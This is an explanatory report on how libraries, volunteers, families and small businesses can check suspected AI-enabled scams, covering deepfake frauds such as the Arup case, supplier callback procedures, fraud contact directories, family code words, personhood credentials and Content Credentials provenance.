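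People can forward a suspicious message to a tip line by text or chat app and get a reply. Because the same scam reaches many people, staff can research it once and reuse the answer. But they can't tell whether someone is frightened or has already paid unless the automatic reply asks. A tip line should also state its hours, because someone who gets no answer by evening may pay the scammer. Wang and colleagues note that China has a police-run national line, 96110, that takes both fraud reports and requests for advice.

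People can post questions on online forums at any hour. *Understanding Help Seeking for Digital Privacy, Safety, and Security on Reddit* (2026) found that r/scams, which had 1.3 million members in January 2026, received the most posts asking for help with digital privacy, safety, or security. Its 151,234 posts were still only 3.7% of the total, and the rest were spread over thousands of communities. People often ask in places they already visit, so the moderator of a gardening or landlords' forum also needs a procedure for answering them.

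A user of a Reddit forum asked an online acquaintance for a video of her saying his name, and she sent it. He wanted to know whether scams sometimes involve a real girl. They might, but a criminal can also make such a video with AI, so a helper should tell him that it doesn't show whether she is real or honest.

Oak and Shafiq report in *Victims, Vigilantes, and Advice Givers* that scam victims often turn to online communities, particularly Reddit, for advice, support and validation. An invented name makes it easier to admit a mistake, but the people replying use invented names too. Chanenson and colleagues had to screen out posts by scammers, and checked especially carefully for posts promoting people who claimed to recover lost money. A sensible rule is to take advice only in the public thread, where others can object, and never to pay anyone who offers to get the money back.

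### What libraries offer

Many library programmes about AI scams are classes. Maryland libraries run a series called Scam Awareness and Financial Education with the state's labor department (Peters, 2026, *Pause, Reflect, Protect*). An Indianapolis librarian developed his course after scammers talked his aunt into giving them remote access to her computer (Shepard, 2025, *Indianapolis Library Program Helps Educate Hoosiers About Scams*). She lost no money only because she didn't bank online. WebJunction lists a talk on AI and scams in Rocky River, Ohio, and a class on identifying AI images in Canmore, Alberta. The Canmore class may be less useful, because training does little to improve people's ability to spot AI-generated faces.

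Some libraries also invite individual questions. In Washington state, Whatcom County's library website urges people to ask staff for help with scams, according to EveryLibrary's *Libraries and Scam/Fraud Prevention*. The library had used a National Science Foundation grant to work with University of Washington researchers on how to teach scam avoidance. Seigel's library offers to help people find reliable information when they are unsure about a message. None of these accounts measures whether people lost less money.

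Librarians need training as well, because one who answers from the first search result may repeat what the scammer's own page says. The Public Library Association's *Artificial Intelligence* page describes a task force, launched in 2026, that is spending its first two years on AI and has begun collecting policies and training material for library staff. Oliver (2026), in *Trust, Verification, and the Role of Libraries in the Age of AI*, reports on a conference session about how AI and search engine optimisation (adjusting pages to rank higher in searches) affect how librarians and the public find and judge information.

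Readers also bring doubtful books and references, and the same two questions apply to them. Chatbots sometimes invent references, often by attaching a made-up title to a real author and a real journal. Confirming that the author exists proves little, so the librarian has to look for the article in the journal's contents list for the year cited. With a suspected AI-written book, the librarian can look for the author's other work, a publisher with a history, and reviews by people who know the subject. If a guide to wild mushrooms fails these checks, the reader should get a different one, whether or not anyone can prove that AI wrote the first.

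### Staff time and federal grants

A second-opinion service costs little but needs someone at the desk. Answering five questions a week at 20 minutes each takes about 87 hours a year, a little over two working weeks. A branch that stops opening on Saturdays may be closing at the only time when people can't ask the bank or the police station instead.

American libraries nearly lost an important source of support in 2025. In March, President Trump ordered cuts to the Institute of Museum and Library Services (IMLS), the federal agency that funds libraries. The administration put 85% of the agency's staff on paid leave and curtailed its grants, according to Publishers Weekly. The American Library Association (ALA) and a union sued, as did 21 state attorneys general. The agency reinstated all the cancelled library grants on 3 December 2025, after a ruling in the states' case, according to ALA's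 *Restore IMLS*.

In April 2026 the ALA and the union reached a settlement that keeps the agency running and bars further layoffs to carry out the order (Democracy Forward, *ALA v Sonderling Settlement Agreement*, 2026). Libraries had meanwhile cut hours, staff and services, including support for older adults, according to the ALA's president, Sam Helmick (ALA, 2026). The ALA was a party to the case, so its account is not impartial.

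But it can't make Congress provide money, and the administration's budget plan for 2027 has none for the agency. American Libraries' *What the Election Results Mean for Libraries* (2026) reports that a House committee has approved level funding, but the bill still has to pass both chambers, and the current stopgap budget expires on 11 December 2026. Local voters have been more generous. Huizenga's *The November 2026 Stacks* (2026) reports that voters approved 41 of the 60 local library funding measures that the campaign group EveryLibrary tracked in November 2026. A library that wants its scam desk to last would be wise to pay for it from its local budget and use federal grants for training.

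### Older volunteers and grandchildren

Some people will ask a friend before they ask an institution. In north-east England, researchers trained fourteen older volunteers as "CyberGuardians", who gave security advice to people they knew. Nicholson reports in *Creating and Understanding CyberGuardians in Communities* that most came from a heritage centre and the University of the Third Age, a learning network for older people. The training workshops covered passwords, scams and protective software, and included a phishing test and a live demonstration of password cracking. The trainers avoided technical language, for example by comparing encryption to juicing an orange.

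Over nine months the volunteers discussed security with about 470 people. Each volunteer had about 34 of these conversations, or one every eight days. The people they spoke with said they had passed the advice on to another 350. The commonly quoted total of 820 counts anyone in both groups twice.

The volunteers gave most of their advice in ordinary conversation. Nicholson, Morrison and colleagues (2021), in *Training and Embedding Cybersecurity Guardians in Older Communities*, argue that these conversations reached people who would be unlikely to look for such information. When the pandemic forced the volunteers to offer workshops online, they struggled to find an audience. One volunteer appeared on regional television, and strangers then stopped the volunteer in the street, but none asked for help.

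Nicholson's team saw signs of better password and phishing habits but had not finished the analysis, and the project didn't measure losses. Most participants were fairly wealthy and well connected. A church or tenants' association that copies the scheme should recruit some volunteers who know isolated people, and give every volunteer a number to ring when a question is too hard.

Grandchildren are another source of second opinions. For LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues (2025), in *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults*, researchers held six focus groups with 37 residents of an independent living facility in the north-eastern United States, aged 70 to 94. Many residents already relied on younger relatives in one of three ways:

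- They let unknown callers leave a message, as one resident's grandson had advised. This screened out scammers, but some residents missed urgent medical calls.
- They rang family members to check a story, which doesn't work when nobody picks up.
- They agreed on code words or asked questions that only family could answer. One woman told a "grandson" that she had three and asked which he was, and he hung up.

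The last method works only if the person is suspicious enough to use it, and a good voice clone may not raise suspicion. The evidence is also limited to what people in one building said they do or would do, and the researchers didn't test anyone with a call. Still, the method is free, and a grandchild whose voice could be copied has a personal reason to help.

### When the person doesn't believe it

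The hardest question comes from a relative who asks, "How do I convince my father?" Wang and colleagues found that, of 3,979 Reddit posts recording an older person's reaction to a warning, 68% described resistance or continued involvement with the scammer. They also collected 3,933 posts from Baidu Tieba, a Chinese forum site. In 42% of the Tieba posts where a relative confronted the older person, that person still believed the scam.

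The reaction depended heavily on the type of scam, as the Reddit posts show:

| Type of scam | Target resisted the warning or stayed involved | Someone prevented the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | 90.7% | 14.4% |
| Investment | 86.3% | 13.8% |
| Posing as an organisation or authority | 31.5% | 57.7% |
| Phishing or account takeover | 28.2% | 46.9% |

The two columns come from different subsets of posts. The figures probably overstate resistance, because a family whose father listens at once has little reason to post. Language models labelled the posts, but their labels for reactions closely matched those of human coders on a fresh sample of 1,000 posts.

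People who resisted warnings often had reasons. One woman said that even if her online partner was fake, he was someone who talked kindly to her. A grandfather ignored a police warning because he trusted his understanding of his bank's alerts. Another accepted that the earlier health-product sellers had been swindlers but was sure the latest one wasn't. One family spent a day persuading a grandmother to return an oxygen machine, but she changed her mind again after one call from the great-aunt who had introduced the seller.

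A relative who correctly identifies a scam may still be unable to stop it. Relatives were among those who spotted the scam in 74.4% of the Reddit posts, and banks or other institutions in 2.3%, although relatives also write many of the posts. Without the older person's consent, relatives may have no legal power to act. Families locked accounts or changed passwords in 33.3% of posts where the target accepted the warning and in 8.9% where the target resisted. Where the target resisted, families more often monitored the person's phone or took over the finances. One relative who did this found that the scammer was coaching the victim on how to win back control.

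Wang and colleagues advise against direct arguments at home and suggest trying a trusted doctor, an old friend or a peer from outside the family. They didn't test this, but it fits the story of the great-aunt, whose word counted for more than a day of argument. A librarian whom a worried son approaches could suggest that he:

1. asks who his father still listens to, and explains the facts to that person;
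2. tells the bank's fraud team what he has seen, without expecting the bank to tell him anything in return;
3. offers his father a check to make himself, such as looking up the investment firm on the regulator's website;
4. gets legal advice before touching any account, and contacts the local service that protects vulnerable adults if his father no longer seems able to decide for himself;
5. keeps visiting even if his father goes on paying, because a quarrel leaves the scammer as the only friendly voice.

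A test withdrawal is a poor check for the father to make, because fraudulent schemes can afford to pay some people early. One Tieba poster's mother-in-law got her full 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) back from a suspicious scheme within ten months, which made a previously sceptical relative less doubtful.

The librarian also needs to be careful with the son. Of the Reddit posts, 1,530 concerned exploitation by a caregiver or relative, so the person asking for control of an old man's money may be the one exploiting him. The librarian should give the son general advice without revealing whether his father has visited or what his father asked.

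### Wrong answers, liability and people who never ask

Calling a scam genuine is a much more dangerous mistake than calling a genuine message fake. Suppose a desk sees 100 messages a year, of which 80 are fake, and the helper judges both kinds correctly 90% of the time. The helper will call 74 messages fake and be wrong about two of them. The helper will call the other 26 genuine, and eight of those will be scams, so almost a third of the reassurances would be wrong. The best protection is a rule that nobody at the desk calls a message genuine until the real organisation has confirmed it.

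Telling someone that a genuine message is fake can also do harm, if they then ignore a court date or a real fraud alert. Sending them to the real organisation to check helps avoid both that mistake and calling a fake message genuine.

A wrong answer may lead to a complaint or a legal claim. The rules differ between countries and states, so a library or association should ask its insurer or lawyer before it advertises the service. It can reduce the risk by giving people a slip that lists what the helper checked and when. Helpers should never log in, hold a password or make a payment for someone. They shouldn't advise on whether an investment is good, but they can show a person how to look up the seller.

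A more serious limit is that someone has to ask. The older person was among those who spotted the scam in only 14.4% of the Reddit posts that Wang and colleagues studied. A caller who demands secrecy is trying to prevent this conversation, and someone who is in love or expects to be rich has no doubts to ask about. Volunteers and home-care workers can raise the subject themselves ("Had any odd calls this week?"). When people are sure nothing is wrong, often the only person who might still stop the scam is someone who sees the payment and steps in unasked, such as a bank teller.

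## Confirming that a person or organisation is who they claim to be

To check with an organisation that a message is genuine, a helper has to know how to reach the real organisation. Sam typed in the tax agency's web address himself, and Ruth rang her tax preparer on a number from last year's invoice, so whoever wrote the email had no influence over whom they reached. People also need an independent way to contact a colleague, supplier or lawyer when checking their identity, because criminals can now fake a face on a screen, a familiar voice and caller ID.

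### The video call at Arup

The $25.6 million fraud on Arup that Ferraro described to the Senate began in January 2024 with an email. It appeared to come from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain and invited a finance employee in Hong Kong to a video conference about confidential transactions. Fortune (2024) reports that the employee was suspicious at first but put his suspicions aside.

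The criminals had made the deepfakes on the call from YouTube clips, according to the police account in Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024). The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator in June 2024, adds that the meeting was a recording, so nobody on the screen could hear or answer the employee. The criminals ended the call on a pretext and sent further instructions by instant message. The employee sent the money to five local bank accounts.

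Asking a question that required an answer would probably have exposed the recording. Hong Kong's police now advise people to ask a caller to turn their head. They also suggest asking the caller to switch to another language, according to IFEC (2025), the city's investor education body. These tests work well against a recording but much less well against software that changes a live caller's face. In the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025), Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, describes making a live fake of himself with open-source software. It took him only about 45 minutes, though the result wasn't very convincing.

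Greig also says that the criminals had not compromised any of Arup's systems, so security software had no break-in to detect. But the employee could have called the finance chief's office on the number in the company directory before making any of the 15 transfers.

Voices are no safer, as the Barrington experiment showed, and criminals are using voice clones against companies. Kobie (2026), in *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls*, reports a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 41% of corporate security chiefs said AI deepfake attacks had hit them in the past year. This figure excludes attacks they did not notice.

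The number on the display is even weaker evidence, because callers can buy a service that shows any number they like. In July 2026, according to The Circuit, Britain's National Crime Agency charged five Londoners over one such service, Russian Coms, which criminals had used for more than 1.8 million scam calls. Phone companies check some calls automatically, but a familiar number is still weak evidence of who is calling.

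### What still settles identity

The methods that still work depend on something the criminal can't copy from a video, usually because the parties arranged it before the request arrived.

| Method | What a criminal would have to do | Where it usually breaks |
|---|---|---|
| A secret agreed in advance | Learn the secret | People forget it or don't think to ask |
| A contact route already on file | Take over the real phone or mailbox, or alter the file | The person checking uses the number in the request |
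| A credential that someone else vouches for | Fool the person vouching, or steal the credential | The criminal borrows the name of someone who really holds it |
| A meeting in person | Turn up and pass for the real person | It is slow, and a stranger's face proves nothing |

Meeting in person is most useful for confirming identity when the two people already know each other. Sharon Brightwell met the driver who collected her cash, but she couldn't tell from that who had sent him.

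In-person meetings are most useful for setting up the other methods. A family can agree on a code word over lunch, and a bank can check a customer's passport before recording their phone number. An employer worried about the fake job applicants that the FBI describes can ask a remote recruit to collect a laptop in person. If the employer has no office nearby, a library or chamber of commerce could hand over the laptop after checking the recruit's identity card.

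### Checking a supplier's new bank details

For most small organisations, the most important check is a phone call. Suppose Priya keeps the accounts part-time for a roofing firm. She gets an email from a supplier's account manager saying that the supplier has changed banks and giving new details for an £18,000 invoice due on Friday. A call in his voice follows. The invoice is close to the average loss from this type of fraud. UK Finance counted 2,305 cases of invoice and mandate fraud in 2025, with losses of £41.3 million, or about £17,900 each.

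1. Priya leaves the old bank details in the system and doesn't reply. She then decides what to do about Friday. Waiting is safest, but paying the old account is usually a reasonable choice. If the request is fake, the supplier gets its money, and if the supplier really has closed the account, the bank will normally send the payment back. This step fails when the caller says that the slates won't leave the yard until the new account has the money.
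2. She finds a phone number that is older than the request, on a signed contract or last year's printed invoice. The number at the bottom of the email is useless, and one from a search engine may be a scammer's. A patient criminal may also have planted the number. He writes in March to say that the supplier has a new phone number, and in April to say that it has a new bank. A change of phone number therefore needs the same check as a change of bank account.
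3. She switches channel. The request came by email, so she phones. UK Finance says that criminals often commit this fraud by intercepting emails or breaking into an email account. If someone has broken into the supplier's mailbox, the fake request comes from the real address, perhaps in the middle of a real conversation, and the criminal will answer any reply.
4. She asks for the accounts department, not the account manager, and starts with an open question: "Have you changed anything about how we pay you?" If the answer is yes, she asks them to read out the last four digits of the new account and compares them with the email. If she reads the digits out herself, a busy clerk may just say "that sounds right".
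5. The firm's owner, who hasn't spoken to the caller, releases the first payment to the new account. This fails if the owner is up a ladder and tells her to get on with it.
6. She notes the number she dialled, who answered and when. If the request was fake, she tells the supplier, whose other customers are probably getting the same email, and then the trade association. If anyone has already paid, she rings the firm's bank before doing either.

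Clerks most often skip these steps because they feel they can't keep an important person waiting. The owner can address this in advance with one written paragraph saying that nobody will blame a clerk for a day's delay and that no one, including the owner, can waive the check by phone. If the owner could waive it by phone, a criminal who had cloned the supplier's voice could get past the check by cloning the owner's too.

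### A fake lawyer to confirm a fake boss

A second opinion is worthless if the caller chooses who gives it. On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against three people accused of stealing about $129 million from companies around the world. They have not yet stood trial. The US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that police arrested them in Spain and Britain between June and September, and that extradition requests are pending.

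ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) describes the alleged method. An accounting employee got an email that appeared to come from the chief executive, asking for help with a confidential deal. A phone or video call followed, with AI imitating the executive's voice and sometimes his image. The caller told the employee to contact a lawyer at a major firm, and another member of the group posed as the lawyer and gave the payment instructions.

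An employee who spoke to both might reasonably think that two people had confirmed the deal. According to Brinsa's commentary on the indictment, *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money*, the group generally used the names of real lawyers at real firms, so looking the lawyer up would have made the story more convincing. One of the accused also had a handwritten script for these calls. If the employee asked whether anyone else had signed the confidentiality agreement, the lawyer was to say that the chief executive had expected the question and that the answer was "not yet", which would have made asking a colleague feel like disobeying the boss.

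Brinsa compares two of the alleged targets. An employee of a New York investment bank authorised a wire of about $2.85 million, but the bank's back office stopped it, for reasons the indictment doesn't explain. A month later, a Rhode Island bank lost about $2.68 million to the same routine. Two cases prove little, but the back office had a clear advantage because its staff had not heard the story told to the employee. For the same reason, the roofing firm's owner should not join the call with the supplier.

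### What it costs to check every request

A check on every request will hold up many honest ones, and an association that recommends it should know roughly how many. Suppose that 200 roofing firms receive 1,000 requests a year to change a supplier's bank details, and that ten are fake. Suppose too that a callback exposes nine of the ten, and that one genuine request in ten can't be confirmed at the first attempt, because nobody answers or the person who answers hasn't heard about the change. These numbers are invented for illustration. The share of held requests that turn out to be fake is then

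ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f),

where p is the share of requests that are fake (0.01), s the share of fakes that the check exposes (0.9) and f the share of genuine requests that it holds up (0.1). The result is 0.083, or about one in twelve.

| Illustrative numbers | Check every change of bank details | Check every invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Requests checked in a year | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Fakes among them | 10 | 10 |
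| Fakes held | 9 | 9 |
| Genuine requests held | 99 | 4,999 |
| Share of held requests that are fake | 1 in 12 | 1 in 556 |
| Calls at ten minutes each | 167 hours | 8,333 hours |

A sensible rule is to phone to confirm new payees and changed details, but not routine payments. Phoning about changes takes each firm less than an hour a year, plus some follow-up, while phoning about every invoice would be impractical.

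Even under that rule, eleven of every twelve held requests come from honest suppliers. Priya should therefore hold an unconfirmed request without accusing anybody. A second call the next morning will clear most of them. The danger is that after eleven harmless delays she approves the twelfth request without confirming it.

The rule also appears to save more than it costs. Businesses in UK Finance's figures lost an average of about £23,000 per case in 2025 and recovered 38% of that. If three of the ten fakes would otherwise have succeeded, the checks save the roofers about £39,000 a year for some 200 hours of work, including the follow-up calls. But if only one request in 1,000 is fake, the saving falls to about £19 an hour, which may not cover a bookkeeper's wage. An association can find out which rate is closer to its own by asking its members to count fake requests for a year.

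### Registers, scam notices and allowed lists

Priya can use the number on an old invoice because the firm already knows the supplier. Membership bodies and regulators are most useful when the other party is a stranger and somebody else has to supply the number.

The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, keeps a public register of the people and firms it has authorised. Solicitors renew their practising certificates every year, so those who leave come off the register. The authority also publishes notices about bogus firms and criminals who misuse a real solicitor's name. A typical notice lists the email address or phone number the impostor used and whether a genuine firm of that name exists.

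The fake lawyers in the New York case show how to use such a register. Finding a lawyer's name there proves only that such a lawyer exists. The contact details are more useful, because someone at the firm's listed number could say whether the lawyer had any such client. The notices help only when they contain a match. A criminal who started using a name yesterday won't be in them, and anyone who takes a missing notice for a clean record is worse off than before they checked. The effect of the notices is unknown, because they don't show how many people looked a firm up and kept their money.

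An allowed list names the genuine bodies so that people can treat anyone else who claims to be one as suspect. UK Finance says that lists of registered investment firms and government agencies are helping to reduce investment and impersonation scams. Its entry on the lists gives no numbers, and the national totals don't show whether the lists are working. In 2025, losses to criminals posing as the police or a bank fell by 18%, but losses to investment scams rose by 40%. The lists may have slowed the rise, or they may have made no difference. The entry also doesn't include who decides which bodies to list or how often the lists are updated. An out-of-date list can harm an honest new firm by making it look like a fraud.

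A small association can also use its members' directory to help people confirm a member's identity. The directory needs a phone number for each member, and somebody must have rung that number within the past year. The most common mistake is to let members edit their own entries through an emailed link, because a criminal who takes over a member's mailbox can then change the number that others use to check.

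### Directories that connect fraud desks

If Priya has already paid, her bank has to reach the bank that received the money before the criminal moves it. Customer service lines are no use for this, so American banks have two directories for reaching each other. One belongs to the American Bankers Association and the other to Nacha, which writes the rules for the ACH network, the system that carries direct deposits and many bill payments.

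| | American Bankers Association's directory | Nacha's registry |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Banks and credit unions that choose to | Every financial institution on the ACH network, by rule |
| Who can look things up | Institutions that supply their own fraud contacts | Registered institutions, regional payments associations, the two network operators and a US Treasury bureau |
| Payments covered | Checks, wires, ACH and instant payments | ACH, with optional sections for others, including checks and wires |
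| Size in 2026 | 2,443 banks | Nearly 87,000 contacts |
| Price | Free | Free |

*ABA unveils updated fraud contact directory* (ABA Banking Journal, 2024) reports that the association's directory began as a tool for settling claims over bad checks and added electronic payments in 2024. It opened to foreign banks in March 2026 (ABA Banking Journal, 2026), which could matter a great deal because the accused in the New York case allegedly had employees wire money to accounts across the world. The American Bankers Association's *ABA Opens Fraud Contact Directory to International Banks* reports that more than half of all US banks have joined the directory, which is also open to banks outside the association. But the directory helps only if the sending and receiving banks are both in it. If banks had joined at random, both would be in it for little more than a quarter of all pairs. The share of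 payments covered depends on whether the largest banks are among the 2,443 banks in the directory.

Nacha's *ACH Contact Registry* describes a rule that applies to every financial institution on the ACH network. Each must register either two named people or a department, with a phone number and email address that staff answer during business hours. General customer service lines don't qualify. Institutions must report changes within 45 days and verify their details once a year, or risk a fine.

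Under these rules, an entry can be wrong for six weeks without a violation, and a fraud discovered on a Friday evening may not be addressed until Monday. The registration rules also do not require anyone to answer an inquiry, although Nacha says the industry expects a timely reply. Nacha (2023) reminded members that leaving former employees in the registry is a violation, which suggests that some institutions had done so.

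The registry held over 44,000 contacts at the time of that reminder and nearly 87,000 by July 2026. That month, according to Nacha (2026), its members admitted the Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service, which had asked to join so that it could find the right people at banks. This is some evidence that the registry is useful, but the number of contacts does not measure how many calls are made or how much money is recovered.

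The evidence for the bankers' directory is no better. An earlier version of the American Bankers Association's *ABA Fraud Contact Directory* page asked banks to send in stories of money they had recovered using the directory. The association does publish a result for its portal for checking the payee's name on US Treasury checks, which it credits with preventing more than $3 million in fraud on about $2 billion of checks. It could collect similar figures for the directory by asking each fraud desk to log the time of the call, the amount at risk and the amount recovered.

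### Vouching from person to person

Registers need a central body that everyone accepts. In the early 1990s Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, tried to do without one. His encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), gives each user a public key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and a private key that unlocks it. It is hard to know whether a public key labelled as Ann's belongs to her or to someone posing as her.

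Zimmermann's answer was the web of trust. Ann meets Ben, shows him her passport and reads out a short code that identifies her key. Ben adds his digital signature to the key. Carol, who has never met Ann but has checked Ben's key and trusts his judgement, can now accept Ann's key. By default, GnuPG, a widely used free version of the program, accepts a key signed by one person the user fully trusts or by three people the user trusts only somewhat.

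PGP's web of trust stayed small. When Ulrich and colleagues analysed it in 2011, only about 45,000 of some 2.7 million public keys belonged to the main cluster, in which a chain of signatures connects every key to every other. One reason was that PGP was hard to use. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999), Whitten and Tygar gave twelve people 90 minutes to sign and encrypt an email with it. Only a third succeeded, and a quarter accidentally sent the secret message unencrypted.

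The scheme also required people to do tedious work now for the sake of strangers later, when most people want to write to those they already know. Another weakness was that anyone could add a signature to anyone else's key. In 2019 vandals attached so many junk signatures to two well-known developers' keys that other people's software could not handle them. In response, GnuPG began ignoring strangers' signatures from public key servers by default.

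Vouching has lasted longer in groups that have a reason to do it. Debian, a volunteer software project, still asks newcomers to have existing members sign their cryptographic keys. A trade association can do something similar without cryptography by asking two members who have met an applicant to vouch for them before they join its chat group. Each member should say what they know, such as "I've been to her yard", since "I know him" may only mean that they have exchanged messages. An honest voucher can still be wrong about a person's character, and two good references can give a swindler the trust that affinity fraud requires.

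Professional networks vouch for members with badges. LinkedIn members can verify their identity by showing a government document to an outside company, or their workplace by confirming a work email address. A badge shows that someone once passed that check, but not that the same person controls the account today or that a job advertised from it exists.

The meaning of a verification badge can also change without readers noticing. In November 2022 Twitter began selling its blue tick without checking buyers' identities, and a fake account for the drug company Eli Lilly soon announced free insulin. The safest way to use a verified profile is to get the person's name from it, then call their employer's switchboard and ask for them.

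### Personhood credentials

Some researchers want a credential that proves much less than a name. Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues proposed it in *Personhood Credentials* (2024), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and other organisations. The holder proves to a website that they are a real person, and nothing else. The proposal depends on two limits of AI systems as its proponents saw them in 2024: AI can't pass for a human being face to face, and it can't break the best cryptography. One version would work like this:

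1. A person goes to an issuer, such as a government office, and proves that they exist and have no credential yet.
2. Their phone creates a secret key, and the issuer adds the matching public key to a list of valid ones.
3. When a website asks for proof, the phone uses a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The website learns that the visitor's key is on the list but not which key it is.
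4. The phone also calculates a pseudonym from the secret key and the website's name. The same person always gets the same pseudonym on one site and a different one on every other.

The website can therefore limit each person to one account, while the issuer can't see which sites people visit and websites can't match their records of the same person. Someone running 500 fake profiles on a dating site would need credentials from 500 people. But a criminal is also a real person who can get a credential honestly, and the credential doesn't show which person is on the phone, so the scheme would not have helped Brightwell or the employee at Arup.

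Even that benefit weakens if poor people sell or rent out their credentials, a risk Adler and colleagues acknowledge. They also list dangers to free expression, fair access and the balance of power between people and issuers. Critics of digital identity schemes make these objections more strongly. Once these credentials exist, websites may demand them from people who only want to read. People without documents or a suitable phone would lose access, and issuers could refuse or cancel credentials. Having multiple issuers would reduce that power but also let one person collect several credentials.

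Later events have given the critics some support. World (formerly Worldcoin), a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, scans irises to make sure that nobody registers twice. In March 2024, Spain's data protection agency ordered it to stop collecting data there. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner did the same that May, judging its collection of face and iris images unnecessary and excessive. In May 2025, a Kenyan court ordered it to delete Kenyans' biometric data. World nevertheless began scanning in the United States that month.

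Governments may get further. A 2024 EU law gave member states until the end of 2026 to offer people a digital identity wallet, an app that can prove a single fact such as the holder's age. In June 2024, a group of cryptographers warned that the planned design would let websites and issuers link a person's visits, and urged the EU to use anonymous credentials similar to those Adler and colleagues describe. Whichever design the EU adopts, libraries and post offices would be natural places to help people without a smartphone or passport enrol.

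### Family code words

A family can use an agreed code word to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. The World Economic Forum's *Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive* (2025) lists "safe words" among good practices for companies, alongside callbacks to numbers checked in advance. The Hong Kong police and Brightwell's relatives also recommend a code word.

The evidence behind this advice is mostly anecdotal. In *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), an interview study of blind and partially sighted people, one participant described older people she knew receiving fake emergency calls in AI-generated voices. Her family then agreed on code words without any institution suggesting it. A method that works by ear is especially valuable to people who can't see a caller's face, since they can't watch for odd movements. The family found the idea sensible, as did the residents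 LaRubbio and colleagues interviewed. Neither study shows how often a code word stops a fraud.

Two things have to go right during the call, and people tend to plan only for the first. Suppose that 70 families in 100 still remember their word after a year, and that half of those think to ask for it while a "grandson" is sobbing. Only 35 are then protected. Both figures are guesses, but the experiment by Daiku and colleagues on distracted readers suggests that the second is the harder one to improve. A few choices make the word more likely to work:

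- The family agrees on it in person and avoids anything on social media, such as a pet's name.
- They tie it to a trigger: whoever hears a request for urgent money asks for the word, however genuine the voice sounds.
- The person who answers the phone never says it first. A criminal who gets no answer will often try "I can't remember, I've hit my head".
- A missing word means "hang up and ring back", not "refuse to help". A real grandson who has just crashed his car may well forget it.
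- They replace the word once anyone has used it on a call, because a stranger may have been listening.

The fourth choice matters most because, when someone forgets the word, it prompts a check through a second channel. It also limits the harm of a false alarm, which for a family could mean leaving a frightened child without help.

A congregation or tenants' association could easily check whether its members remember their code words. Three months after a talk about them, a volunteer could phone both people in 30 pairs of relatives and ask whether they still remember their word, without asking them to say it. Each pair would then compare words privately and report only whether they matched. This would test memory only when people are calm. To learn whether they would ask for the word under pressure, the group would need to stage a mock emergency call, with members' consent in advance.

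## Checking where a picture, recording or document came from

A family can ask a caller for a code word, but someone who receives a photograph, voice message or letter has only the file. To check it, they need to know who made it and whether anyone has changed it since. They can trace the file back to its source and ask, or read any provenance data that a camera or program attached to it. The main standard for such data is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, OpenAI and Sony.

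### How Content Credentials work

The process starts when a camera saves a photograph or a program exports a file.

1. The camera or program writes a list of statements about the file, such as the model of camera, the time and whether AI made any of it.
2. It calculates a hash of the picture, a number that depends on every part of the data. If someone changes one pixel, the hash comes out completely different, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.
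3. It combines the hash and the statements into a record and signs the record with a secret key. It also attaches a certificate, in which an issuer vouches for the owner of the key.
4. A time-stamping service may add a signed time, so that nobody has to rely on the camera's clock.
5. When someone edits the picture, the editing program writes and signs a new record at export and keeps the earlier one with it.
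6. A viewer, which can be a website or an app, checks the result.

The viewer accepts a file only if it passes three tests:

- H(picture) = h, where H is the hash calculation and h is the hash in the record. This fails if someone changed the picture.
- The signature matches the record and the public key in the certificate. This fails if someone changed the record.
- The certificate traces back to an issuer on a trust list, a published list of accepted issuers. This fails if a stranger signed the file with a homemade certificate.

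C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, bases trust on the identity of the signer, which is usually the company behind the camera or program rather than the photographer. A valid record therefore proves who signed it and that the file has not changed since.

Valid Content Credentials do not prove that a picture is true. C2PA says that they do not show whether the information in them is true. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), a paper on AI-generated images as evidence, adds that valid credentials can't verify that the event in a picture took place. A signing camera will sign a photograph of actors pretending to be injured, and it may also sign a photograph of a screen showing an AI-generated picture. Someone can also post a genuine photograph of a flood in 2024 as news from this morning.

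### Invisible watermarks

A watermark in this sense is a faint pattern in the picture or sound itself that software can detect but people don't notice. The best known is SynthID, from Google DeepMind. A watermark fails in different circumstances from a signed record.

| | Content Credentials | Invisible watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Where the information sits | In data attached to the file | In the pixels or the sound |
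| What a reader can learn | Signer, device or program, time, recorded edits | Usually only that a particular company's tool made the file |
| After a screenshot | Gone | Often still detectable |
| Result of a check | Valid, invalid or missing | Detected or not, with some chance of error |
| How someone can defeat it | Delete the attached data | Distort the file until the detector misses the pattern |

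In May 2026 OpenAI began to put both attached data and a watermark into the images its tools make. Its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that attached data can disappear when someone uploads, resizes, converts or screenshots an image, while a watermark is more likely to survive but carries less information. The company added watermarks to audio in July.

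Removing the attached data can take no skill. In a test described in The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*, the download button in OpenAI's video tool Sora kept a video's credentials, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without them.

### A photograph of a flooded bridge

Suppose Nadia, a freelance photographer, takes a picture of water running over Mill Bridge with a camera that signs its files. She crops and brightens it, then posts it on a social platform. Someone sends a screenshot of the picture to a neighbourhood chat group with the caption "Mill Bridge has collapsed and the county is hiding it". Tom, who is in the group, takes his phone to Sam at the library.

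| Version of the picture | Record | What someone can conclude from the file |
|---|---|---|
| From the camera | Camera, time, hash and signature | A camera of that make signed the file, and nobody has changed it |
| After editing | A second record with the crop and the brightening, plus the first record | Also which program exported it and which edits the program recorded |
| On the platform | None, because the platform removed it | Nothing about its origin |
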